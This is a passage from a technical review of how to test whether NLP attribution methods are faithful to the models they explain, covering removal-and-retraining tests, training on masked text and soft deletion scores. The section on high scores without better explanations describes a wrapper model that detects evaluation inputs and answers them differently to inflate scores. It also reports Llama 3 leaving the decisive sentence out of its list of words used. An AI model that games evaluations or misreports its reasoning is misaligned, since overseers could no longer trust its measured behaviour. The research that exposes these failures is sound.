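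Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and corrected one of its weaknesses. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose an attribution correctly reports that the model relied on "great". After that word is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the attribution looks unfaithful. Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes a new attribution for the retrained model, and masks the next 10%. A faithful method should now pick out "liked". On the 16-feature dataset, with the weights of a linear model as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the correct order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

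Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa. Their score is the area between the performance curves for an attribution and for random masking, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking. A score of zero means the attribution did no better than random masking. No method was best for every model and task. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa but −13.9 for the LSTM. For the LSTM, attention was the best of four methods on SNLI, at 36.5, but it scored 15.7 on film-review excerpts, where integrated gradients scored 37.8.

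Retraining can also leak the label. If an attribution marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, masking removes it there but leaves it in positive reviews such as "not bad at all". The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. RoBERTa's performance on one synthetic question-answering task rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

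A more basic limitation is that both versions evaluate models other than the one that produced the prediction. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the test meaningful because a fall in accuracy after retraining makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. However, accuracy may not fall even if the original model depended on the removed feature, as the two-feature example shows, because the retrained model can do without it. Madsen and colleagues say that their scores describe an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. Neither version can therefore show why a deployed classifier rejected a particular document.

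### Training the model on shortened texts

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, in which every batch contains each text twice, once whole and once shortened, with the same label. For the shortened copy, the code draws the share of tokens to keep from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then picks the tokens at random. It doesn't use real explanations to pick them because many attribution methods need hundreds or thousands of model runs per text, too many to repeat throughout training. After this training, researchers can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the task model's individual predictions without further retraining.

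This training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. In a separate comparison on SNLI, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with random tokens removed. It also changed the explanation scores considerably. The table shows comprehensiveness, in hundredths, for LIME and for random search, which tries many random rationales per text and keeps the one with the best score.

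| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, Counterfactual Training | Random search, ordinary training | Random search, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness score fell from 55.78 on the ordinary models to 31.62 after Counterfactual Training. Random search scored better than LIME before the change and worse after it, although the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Its sufficiency score changed little except on SNLI, where it worsened by 16.92 points. However, integrated gradients, which used mask tokens as its reference input, improved on both tests on SNLI.

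Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to find words whose removal sends confidence to 0 or 1 when the model hasn't learned to handle the remaining text. They warn against choosing ordinary models for their better scores. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison between two models can't distinguish it from another. Counterfactual Training rewards a model for predicting the label from whatever words remain, so the new model may rely on more of the text. Removing any one set of words would then reduce its confidence less, and its lower comprehensiveness would reflect a real difference in how it makes predictions.

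The training also teaches the model to treat a masked word as unknown. Suppose the data contain "The ending is not dull", labelled positive, and "The ending is very dull", labelled negative, equally often. With the fourth word masked, the texts are identical but have opposite labels, so the best a model can do is give each label a probability of 0.50. If it gives the positive label 0.90 for the full positive sentence, the comprehensiveness of "not" is 0.40. More generally, a model that learns this task well will predict how likely each label is given the remaining words. An ordinary classifier has no reason to respond to the mask token in this way. The result resembles averaging over substitutes, but the classifier learns it in training and doesn't need a language model to propose words.

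Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to every amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, performance on intact texts did not fall, though the models needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training was occasionally unstable on two synthetic tasks. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common label, while the models trained this way matched it.

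They also use a statistical test to check whether masked texts are in-distribution for the model, comparing the network's internal activations on a test text with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Masking guided by an attribution is systematic, so the resulting texts might be out-of-distribution even for a model trained on random masking. The texts passed consistently only after the new training, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. A pass means only that the test found no difference, so it doesn't prove that a text is in-distribution.

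To score a method, Madsen and colleagues mask its top-ranked tokens in steps and recompute the attribution after each step, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. On SST-2, gradients reached 40.4 and leave-one-out reached 54.9 when the attributions ignored whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Leave-one-out reached 171.3 when it kept the sign. Scores can exceed 100 because the "ideal" ranking immediately lowers performance to its level with no words, and a signed method can lower it further by leaving only the evidence for the wrong label. Leave-one-out may also have an advantage because it uses the same mask token as the test.

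The researchers argue that masking during training makes explanations more faithful as well as easier to test. They can't check this by running the same test on an ordinary classifier, because they consider the test invalid there. The new models do score higher than Recursive ROAR, at 45.3 against 32.9 for unsigned integrated gradients on SST-2, but the two results come from different models and different procedures. Recomputing the attribution also means the score evaluates the method, not the single list of word scores a user would see.

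### Testing on a fine-tuned copy

These remedies help only someone who can choose how to train the model. For models that already exist, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on inputs with up to 10% of their elements masked at random. It then tests all attribution methods on that one copy, which avoids retraining for each method, as ROAR does, and the label leak that comes with that retraining.

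The test also removes no more than half the rationale or 10% of the text, whichever is smaller. For a 30-token rationale in a 100-token text, it removes 10 of the rationale's tokens at random, repeats this 50 times, and averages the fall in accuracy. The counterpart of sufficiency removes 10 of the 70 tokens outside the rationale. The limit keeps the inputs similar to the training data, but it also means the copy never has to predict from the rationale alone. The score can therefore show that removing a few of the other words matters little, but not that the rationale is enough, which is what ERASER's sufficiency was meant to measure.

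Zheng and colleagues tested their metric, *F-Fidelity*, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a good explanation, so that they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. For one image classifier and attribution method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, the rank correlation with the correct order was −0.81 for the ordinary removal test, −0.99 for ROAR and 0.60 for *F-Fidelity*. In several other cases, *F-Fidelity* had a correlation of 1.00.

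On text, the ordinary test worked almost as well as *F-Fidelity*. Both recovered the correct order nearly perfectly for LSTM classifiers on SST-2 and BoolQ. For a small Transformer on SST-2, the overall correlation was 0.94 for the ordinary test and 1.00 for *F-Fidelity*. Zheng and colleagues attribute the ordinary test's success on text to the greater robustness of text models. When they masked 10% of the input, accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81% for the image classifier, but only from 82.45% to 79.82% for the LSTM. The Transformer was less robust than the LSTM, and its accuracy fell from 80.85% to 73.28%. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring a model's accuracy at several masking rates, and using the simpler ordinary test if accuracy falls only slightly.

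This is good evidence that unfamiliar text doesn't make removal tests useless. It doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' results, because scores can change greatly while the order of explanations stays the same. But ranking increasingly noisy copies of one explanation is easier than separating two competent methods, and the text models were small, not pretrained models such as BERT. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the original, and their predictions agree less as masking in training increases.

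### Whether familiar inputs are enough

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, doubt that such remedies solve the underlying problem. Making the altered inputs familiar removes one reason to distrust a score, but of the remedies proposed so far they write that "we still lack an affirmative argument for their usefulness". (Their main experiments raise scores without changing the explanations.)

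The either-word classifier, for which "superb" or "gripping" alone is enough, supports their argument. Even if its training data had included every masked version of every review, the comprehensiveness of "superb" would still be 0 in a review with both words. The model's response is meaningful when inputs resemble the training data, but that resemblance doesn't determine which response a faithful explanation should produce.

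Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution's ROAR score can improve after changes that can't make the attribution more informative about the model. In their example, an input consists of two fair coin flips, and the label is the first flip. An attribution ranks the first flip higher for a random half of the inputs and the second flip higher for the rest, depending on what the model or the explanation method treats as important. ROAR removes the higher-ranked flip, and a retrained classifier can then reach 75% accuracy. If we replace both attribution scores with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from the second, the first flip always ranks higher, so ROAR always removes it and accuracy drops to 50%. This lower accuracy counts as a better ROAR score, although the ranking no longer depends on the model.

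Song and colleagues found the same effect on real images. Blurring a heat map uses no information about the picture or the model, so it can't add any. Yet it lowered the retrained models' accuracy, which counts as an improvement under ROAR, in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring makes ROAR remove solid patches. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 70.99% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of about the same area left it with 28.15%. Text has no exact equivalent of a blurred heat map, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the coin example does because it involves no pictures.

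Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a set of permitted changes to the model's input or internal state, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The attribution scores predict the effect of each permitted change. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's output score for token $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted one, then $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$.
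- **Validity.** The model has trained on the altered states, or its training has explicitly prepared it for them.

The definition partly answers Hsia and colleagues because it requires more than validity. Suppose the either-word classifier is trained on masked reviews, with leave-one-out scores as the attribution. Validity holds. Agreement also holds for removing one word, because the scores are measured by removing one word at a time. Both words score 0, so adding their scores predicts no effect from removing the pair. The actual fall is 0.45, so the attribution fails for the pair. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on which removals we choose to have it predict.

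To meet the validity condition, Madsen and colleagues extend masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. They train Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to restore masked tokens at masking rates from 0 to 100%. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Such a model is trained with the mask token at every rate, but the token still stands for a word to be guessed, as it does in BERT, so it is not a neutral replacement.

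The validity condition is harder to accept as part of the meaning of "faithful". If an attribution predicts exactly how an ordinary BERT classifier responds to every possible deletion, this definition still makes it unfaithful, because the classifier never trained on such texts, even though the predictions are all correct. Hase and colleagues' reply to Hooker and colleagues applies here too, since a model's response to a strange input is still that model's behavior. Validity works better as a condition on interpreting the score. When it is not met, comprehensiveness and sufficiency still measure how a classifier reacts to shortened text, but a researcher needs further evidence before concluding that the reaction reflects what the classifier learned about the words.

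## High scores without better explanations

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on both the explanation and how the model responds to shortened texts. Ordinary training puts few limits on that response, so anyone who controls the model can change it almost freely. Hsia and colleagues did this to test Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They raised the combined score on five ERASER datasets without improving the explanations.

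### A wrapper that recognises the test

They put a second BERT classifier, the case detector, in front of the original model. It learns to distinguish full texts, rationales and remainders, meaning the texts that are left once the rationale is gone. For rationales and remainders it also learns which label the model had predicted, so with two labels there are five cases. The detected case decides the output:

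- For a full text, the original model answers as usual.
- For a rationale, the wrapper gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a remainder, it gives the predicted label 0 and some other label 1.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The original model scores the full review 0.7 positive, the rationale "like acting is great" 0.8, and the remaining words 0.4. The wrapper changes the last two scores to 1 and 0, so comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 even though the rationale is the same.

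Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. The model's confidence on the full text then cancels out of the sum:

$$\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\bigr] + \bigl[m(r)_j - m(x)_j\bigr] = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \le 1 - 0 = 1.$$

The sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency reaches 1 only if the model assigns its prediction a probability of 1 given the rationale and 0 given the remainder, which is how the wrapper behaves. If the model's confidence on the full text is $c$, a perfect detector yields a comprehensiveness of $c$ and a sufficiency of $1 - c$.

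On the film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale, the scores changed as follows (sufficiency has the reversed sign):

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after | Sum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
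| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Nearly all the gain is in comprehensiveness. The classifier was about 99% confident on full reviews, so sufficiency could hardly rise. The sums stay below 1 mainly because the detectors made mistakes; they were 85% to 94% accurate on this dataset.

On the film reviews, random explanations reached 0.77 on the wrapped model, about twice LIME's 0.37 on the original model, even though random explanations don't depend on the model at all. The film-review numbers may have been copied from BoolQ by mistake, since they match that row digit for digit and the paper's chart of average confidences implies an original sum of about −0.30, not −0.05. But the finding also holds on MultiRC, where the wrapper raised the sum for random explanations from −0.29 to 0.47, while attention, the best method on the original model, had a sum of 0.11.

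In the published version, Hsia and colleagues report that the detectors correctly classified 99% of full texts, so predictions almost always stayed the same. The F1 score didn't change on the film reviews or BoolQ, but it fell from 71.4 to 70.3 on MultiRC with attention. Attention weights and gradients come from the full text, so they stay the same too. LIME's attributions may change, because LIME runs the model on altered copies of the text, and the detector might misclassify some of those as remainders.

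### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the label

Researchers can block this trick by scoring rationales with a separate model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proposed such a test, EVAL-X, for select-then-predict models in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. In their example, a model classifies handwritten digits from a single selected pixel with 96.0% accuracy because the selector encodes the digit in the pixel's position, much like the generator that Yu and colleagues described.

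EVAL-X trains an evaluator $q$ on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\log q(y \mid \text{mask}(x, s))\bigr],$$

where $s$ records the coin flips and $y$ is the true label. Since the flips are random, the choice of visible features carries no information about the label during training. The evaluator can therefore learn only from the features' values and never learns the selector's code. Given the single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits.

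Hsia and colleagues then constructed explanations that pass this test but use nothing from the model except its predicted label. For a review that the model labels positive, one method picks the words that are most over-represented in positive training reviews. On the film reviews, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. They treated a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so ten words were enough to pass.

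Someone with access to the evaluator can score even higher by searching each review for a single token that makes the evaluator output the model's predicted label. The evaluator then always agrees with the model, which is a perfect score. To search without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their majority vote. With one token per review, the real evaluator reached 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for the full system.

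The word-frequency result is less damaging than it seems, because words such as "superb" are real evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X is meant to measure whether the selected words predict the label. But the word-frequency method gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the label, even if they reach it in different ways. A high EVAL-X score therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful to a particular model. Hase and colleagues had raised the related objection that a specialised evaluator may not reflect the model that performs the task.

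Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a stricter definition. An explanation encodes if the fact that these features were selected adds information about the label beyond the features' own values. In their example, the input is three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches $b$ 90% of the time. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when it is tails encodes, because the choice reveals $c$. An ideal evaluator, which doesn't know how the flip was chosen, would score as follows:

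| What the evaluator sees | Accuracy | Average log-probability of the label |
|---|---|---|
| All three flips | 90% | −0.33 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | 50% | −0.69 |

Given only $a$, the evaluator assigns the matching label a probability of 0.7, because $a$ alone doesn't show whether it matters. The label actually matches 90% of the time, since the explanation shows $a$ only when it matters. The encoding explanation and the complete input therefore have the same accuracy but different log-probabilities. This helps reconcile Hsia and colleagues' result, which used accuracy and a similar ranking measure, with Puli and colleagues' proof that an explanation with the best possible log-probability under EVAL-X never encodes. However, when explanations are limited to one flip, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding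 ones.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the selection adds. They used it on explanations by Llama 3, a large language model from 2024 that nobody had built to mislead the test. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and for all the words the model had used. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

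### Searching for the best score

The wrapper changes the model but not the explanation. A researcher can also keep the model fixed and search for the explanation with the best score. Hase and colleagues' Parallel Local Search runs ten searches per text, each starting from a random rationale of the permitted length. At each step, a search tries a neighbouring rationale and keeps it if the score improves. Hase and colleagues usually allowed every method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

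Even the random search baseline beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and two kinds of training. Parallel Local Search did better still, and had the best comprehensiveness in nine of the ten. Its largest lead over LIME was 20.8 points, on BoolQ with ordinary training (72.8 against 52.0). The table gives results for models also trained on shortened texts, in hundredths and with ERASER's sign conventions.

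| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 | 75.34 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 | 36.25 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 | 33.97 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 | 22.06 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 | 28.57 | 26.96 |

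On Evidence Inference, the search found rationales that left the model 20 points more confident than the whole article did, which makes sufficiency negative. Because lower sufficiency counts as better, a drawback of searching is that it will select one-sided evidence wherever it is available. Counting every negative sufficiency as zero, as Carton and colleagues do, would remove the reward for this. The method also searches separately for each rationale length and each test, so it doesn't produce one ranking of the words.

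Zhou and Shah, in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did look for a single ranking. They call a metric solvable if a search can find the explanation with the best value, which is possible here because the scores need only the model, the text and the explanation. Anyone who takes the scores to mean quality, they argue, has no reason to use LIME in place of the explanation that maximises them. They used a beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all rationale lengths. Apart from the averaging, this is the quantity that Hsia and colleagues write as a sum. For a RoBERTa classifier on SST, the results were:

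| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search kept 100 candidate rankings at each step and took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. With a single candidate, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a score of 0.697.

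Zhou and Shah also checked whether the beam search was merely exploiting the metric. They measured what share of the words must be removed before the predicted label changes, and the beam search did best, at 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. On two other tests it did worse than leave-one-out, which is optimal for them by definition. They then perturbed the rankings with random noise, expecting the scores of a ranking that relied on flukes to drop sharply. The beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but stayed the best.

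These checks all use the same model's reaction to missing words, so they could share its faults. Zhou and Shah ran a more independent check by randomising the labels and inserting text that revealed the new label, so that an accurate model had to rely on it. With one inserted word, the beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all found the cue every time. With a whole sentence inserted for both labels, the beam search's top-ranked words contained 67% of the cue, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for gradients, the weakest real method in the table above. When only one label had an inserted sentence, the figures were 92% for the beam search and 84% for LIME. Removing the sentence then turns a text of one class into a text of the other, which is the kind of change that raises the comprehensiveness score.

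Zhou and Shah conclude that their findings largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law. The findings do show that maximising the scores did little harm for this classifier. But the lead over LIME mostly disappeared in tests where the correct answer was known, so the findings don't show that a higher score means a more faithful explanation.

### Training on the two scores

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, use the scores as a training objective. A task model predicts the label, and an extractor gives each word an importance score. The training loss combines errors on the task, poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and disagreement with human rationales. For a text $x$ with true label $y$, rationale $r$ and cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ (which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability), the comprehensiveness part is

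$$\max\bigl(-\mu,\; \mathcal{L}(x, y) - \mathcal{L}(x \setminus r, y)\bigr) + \mu.$$

The model lowers this term by doing worse on the remainder than on the full text, with no further reward once the gap reaches the margin $\mu$. A matching term for sufficiency rewards the model for doing well on the rationale alone.

Picking the top words is an all-or-nothing step, so the training signal from these two terms can't pass back through it to the extractor. If the two models are separate, the terms change only the task model, and the extractor learns from human rationales alone. The paper describes the rationales as becoming faithful "indirectly", because the task model's behaviour comes to match them. If the two models share an encoder, the terms also affect the extractor through that encoder.

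Across five datasets, the best version beat the strongest competing method by an average of 32.9% on a score that combines faithfulness, agreement with people and task performance, each rescaled between the worst and best method. The faithfulness part consists of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the system was also trained on.

The task model can satisfy this loss in two ways. It can come to rely on the words that the extractor marks, which makes the rationale more faithful. Or it can learn to recognise remainders and answer them badly while still using the whole text for ordinary predictions, as the wrapper does. Training could produce the second solution without anyone intending to cheat, and the two scores can't be used to distinguish it from the first. A test with planted cues could help show whether *UNIREX* models learn the second solution to any degree.

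### Whether the scores can serve as a target

Hase and colleagues think researchers should be comfortable maximising both scores, as long as the model was trained on shortened texts. They reason that if the scores define a good explanation, searching for high scores is the most direct way to find one. Hsia and colleagues answer that "inspiring such efforts is the very purpose of a benchmark". They point out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision, whereas their wrapper raised these scores without any advance in explanation. They conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, even when people use them honestly.

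The wrapper disproves the claim that a high score implies a faithful explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. Ordinary training does not reward a model for being certain and wrong about the text left after a rationale is removed, and Hsia and colleagues had to train a new detector for each pair of model and explanation method. If LIME beats random attributions on a single unmodified classifier, a wrapper can't be the reason. Comparisons between models, such as ERASER's public ranking, are more vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, particularly when one of the models was trained on the scores.

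Scores can also become less informative without any wrapper. Schuff and colleagues had five people rate the answers and explanations of each of ten systems from the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Over successive twelve-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and these ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or negative. This decline is what Goodhart's law predicts, though ten systems is a small sample and the score measures overlap with human annotations, not faithfulness.

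Training on shortened texts gives Hase and colleagues an answer to the wrapper. A detector could still spot these texts, since training makes them familiar but doesn't disguise them. But a model that has learned to predict the label from whatever words remain should give an uncertain prediction for "I this movie. The", so the wrapper would be wrong to predict with certainty that the review is not positive. Measuring accuracy on shortened texts would probably expose this error.

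The three coin flips are a harder case for their position, because they involve no cheating model. Suppose a model has trained on every masked version of the flips and $c$ is heads. It gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 on the full input, 0.7 given only $a$ and 0.5 given only $c$. Sufficiency is therefore 0.2 for $a$ and 0.4 for $c$. Removing $a$ lowers the probability by 0.4, while removing $c$ lowers it by 0.2 on average. A search limited to one flip will choose $a$ on both tests and leave out $c$, the flip that made $a$ matter. The length limit is partly responsible, since $a$ and $c$ together have a perfect sufficiency of 0. But people want short explanations, and a search limited to them will omit this kind of context even when the model is well trained and the scores are accurate.

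Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a spurious cue or auditing a model for fairness. This avoids rewarding high scores for their own sake, though an explanation can help people without being faithful. Planted cues test faithfulness more directly, because the evaluator has information about the cue that isn't available to the explanation method, so the method can't optimise for it. These tests work only for the kinds of cue that researchers can get a model to learn.

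## Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency

Counterfactual Training and fine-tuned copies deal with unfamiliar inputs by changing the model. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Zhao and Aletras instead changed how the tests damage the text. They randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, and the word's attribution score determines how many. They call the resulting tests soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, and they call ERASER's deletion of whole words hard.

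Zhao and Aletras object to hard removal because it makes inputs unfamiliar and because it treats every token in a rationale alike. In their example, attributions A and B agree that "like" and "movie" are the two most important words in a sentence but weight them differently. Suppose A gives "like" 0.9 and "movie" 0.4, and B gives the reverse (these scores are invented, as are those in the examples below). The two-word rationale is the same for both, so A and B get the same hard scores even if the model relies almost entirely on "like".

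ERASER's average over several rationale lengths partly answers this complaint. When the rationale is one word long, A selects "like" and B selects "movie", so their ERASER scores can differ. But the average reflects only part of the words' order, and it doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between their attribution scores. If attribution C gives "like" 0.9 and "movie" 0.89, it selects the same words as A at every length.

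### The procedure

Let $v_i$ be the vector of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution score, a number between 0 and 1. The soft tests take four steps:

1. For sufficiency, keep each element of $v_i$ with probability $a_i$ and otherwise set it to zero.
2. For comprehensiveness, start again from the intact vectors and keep each element with probability $1 - a_i$.
3. Run the model on both damaged texts and record the probability of the class it predicted for the full text.
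4. Normalise both results by the model's response to a sequence of zeros.

In symbols, the damaged vector is

$$v_i' = v_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i),$$

where $e_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones as long as the vector, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $q_i$ is $a_i$ for sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness. Write $x'_S$ and $x'_C$ for the two damaged texts and $N$ for the null difference, the fall in probability when every vector is zero. The formulas then reduce to

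$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, m(x)_j - m(x'_S)_j)}{N}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max(0,\, m(x)_j - m(x'_C)_j)}{N}.$$

Higher scores are better for both Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Unlike Carton and colleagues, Zhao and Aletras do not clip the ratio, so Soft-NC can exceed 1 and Soft-NS can be negative.

Take the text "superb little film", with four numbers per vector. A sufficiency draw might come out like this:

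| Token | Chance of keeping each element | Original vector | One draw | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.75 | (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2) | (0.8, −0.4, 0, 1.2) | (0.6, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9) |
| little | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.2, 0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2) |
| film | 0.25 | (0.4, 0.8, −0.4, −0.8) | (0, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2) |

For comprehensiveness the chances run the other way, and a separate draw might give:

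| Token | Chance of keeping each element | One draw | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.25 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3) |
| little | 0.50 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2) |
| film | 0.75 | (0.4, 0.8, 0, −0.8) | (0.3, 0.6, −0.3, −0.6) |

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the intact text and 0.55 on an all-zero input, so $N$ is 0.40. If the probability is 0.87 after the sufficiency draw, it has fallen by 0.08, and Soft-NS is 1 − 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.80. If it is 0.65 after the comprehensiveness draw, it has fallen by 0.30, and Soft-NC is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

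### Doing without a rationale length

The soft tests don't need a cut-off, because each token's score sets how much that token is damaged. Each test also takes only one model run per draw, whereas ERASER's average takes five.

Zhao and Aletras argue that a good cut-off is hard to find. They computed the hard scores at many rationale lengths for classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT for scientific text). The scores tended to rise as the rationale grew, so choosing the length with the best score favours long rationales. They recommend judging the attribution as a whole and deciding how many words to display on practical grounds.

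That separation has a drawback when an application shows users only the ten highest-scoring words. The soft scores evaluate the full attribution, so they don't show whether those ten words are enough for the prediction, which is what a user would probably take the display to mean.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The formulas work only if every score lies between 0 and 1. Attention weights do, but integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) can give negative scores or scores above 1. These are three of the five methods that Zhao and Aletras tested, so they must have converted the scores somehow, but they do not state the rule. Huang and Chan (2026) list this range as an assumption in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

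The rule matters. Suppose a gradient method gives "superb" 2.0, "little" 0.5 and "film" −1.0. Three reasonable conversions give different tests:

| Conversion | superb | little | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drop the signs, then divide by the largest score | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Set negative scores to 0, then divide by the largest score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

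In the sufficiency test, "film" keeps half its elements under the second rule and none under the other two. Stretching can also defeat the purpose of the method by turning scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 into 1, 0 and 0, a hard rationale of one word. Yet Zhao and Aletras think soft tests have an advantage when scores are evenly spread, because a hard cut-off discards words nearly as important as the ones it keeps.

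Leaving the scores unchanged causes a different problem. Texts in their Evidence Inference data average 363 tokens, and attention weights sum to 1, so the mean weight in a text of that length is about 0.003. Soft sufficiency would then zero more than 99% of all elements, and soft comprehensiveness would zero almost none.

Even with scores in the right range, the tests do not reward an attribution for getting the sizes right. Consider a linear model in which "superb" adds 0.30 to the probability and "film" adds 0.10, on top of 0.55 for no text. Scores of 0.75 and 0.25 state the proportions exactly. If we ignore the rule that counts negative falls as zero, the average results are:

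| Score for "superb" | Score for "film" | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution that exaggerates the difference does better than the accurate one on both tests, although their importance scores have the same sum. An attribution that gives every word the maximum score gets a perfect result, because the sufficiency test then removes nothing and the comprehensiveness test removes everything. Huang and Chan's later correction accounts for the effect of the average score, but not for the exaggeration. So the soft tests respond to differences that hard tests ignore, but a better soft score doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution's weights are more accurate.

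### Random draws and shrinking vectors

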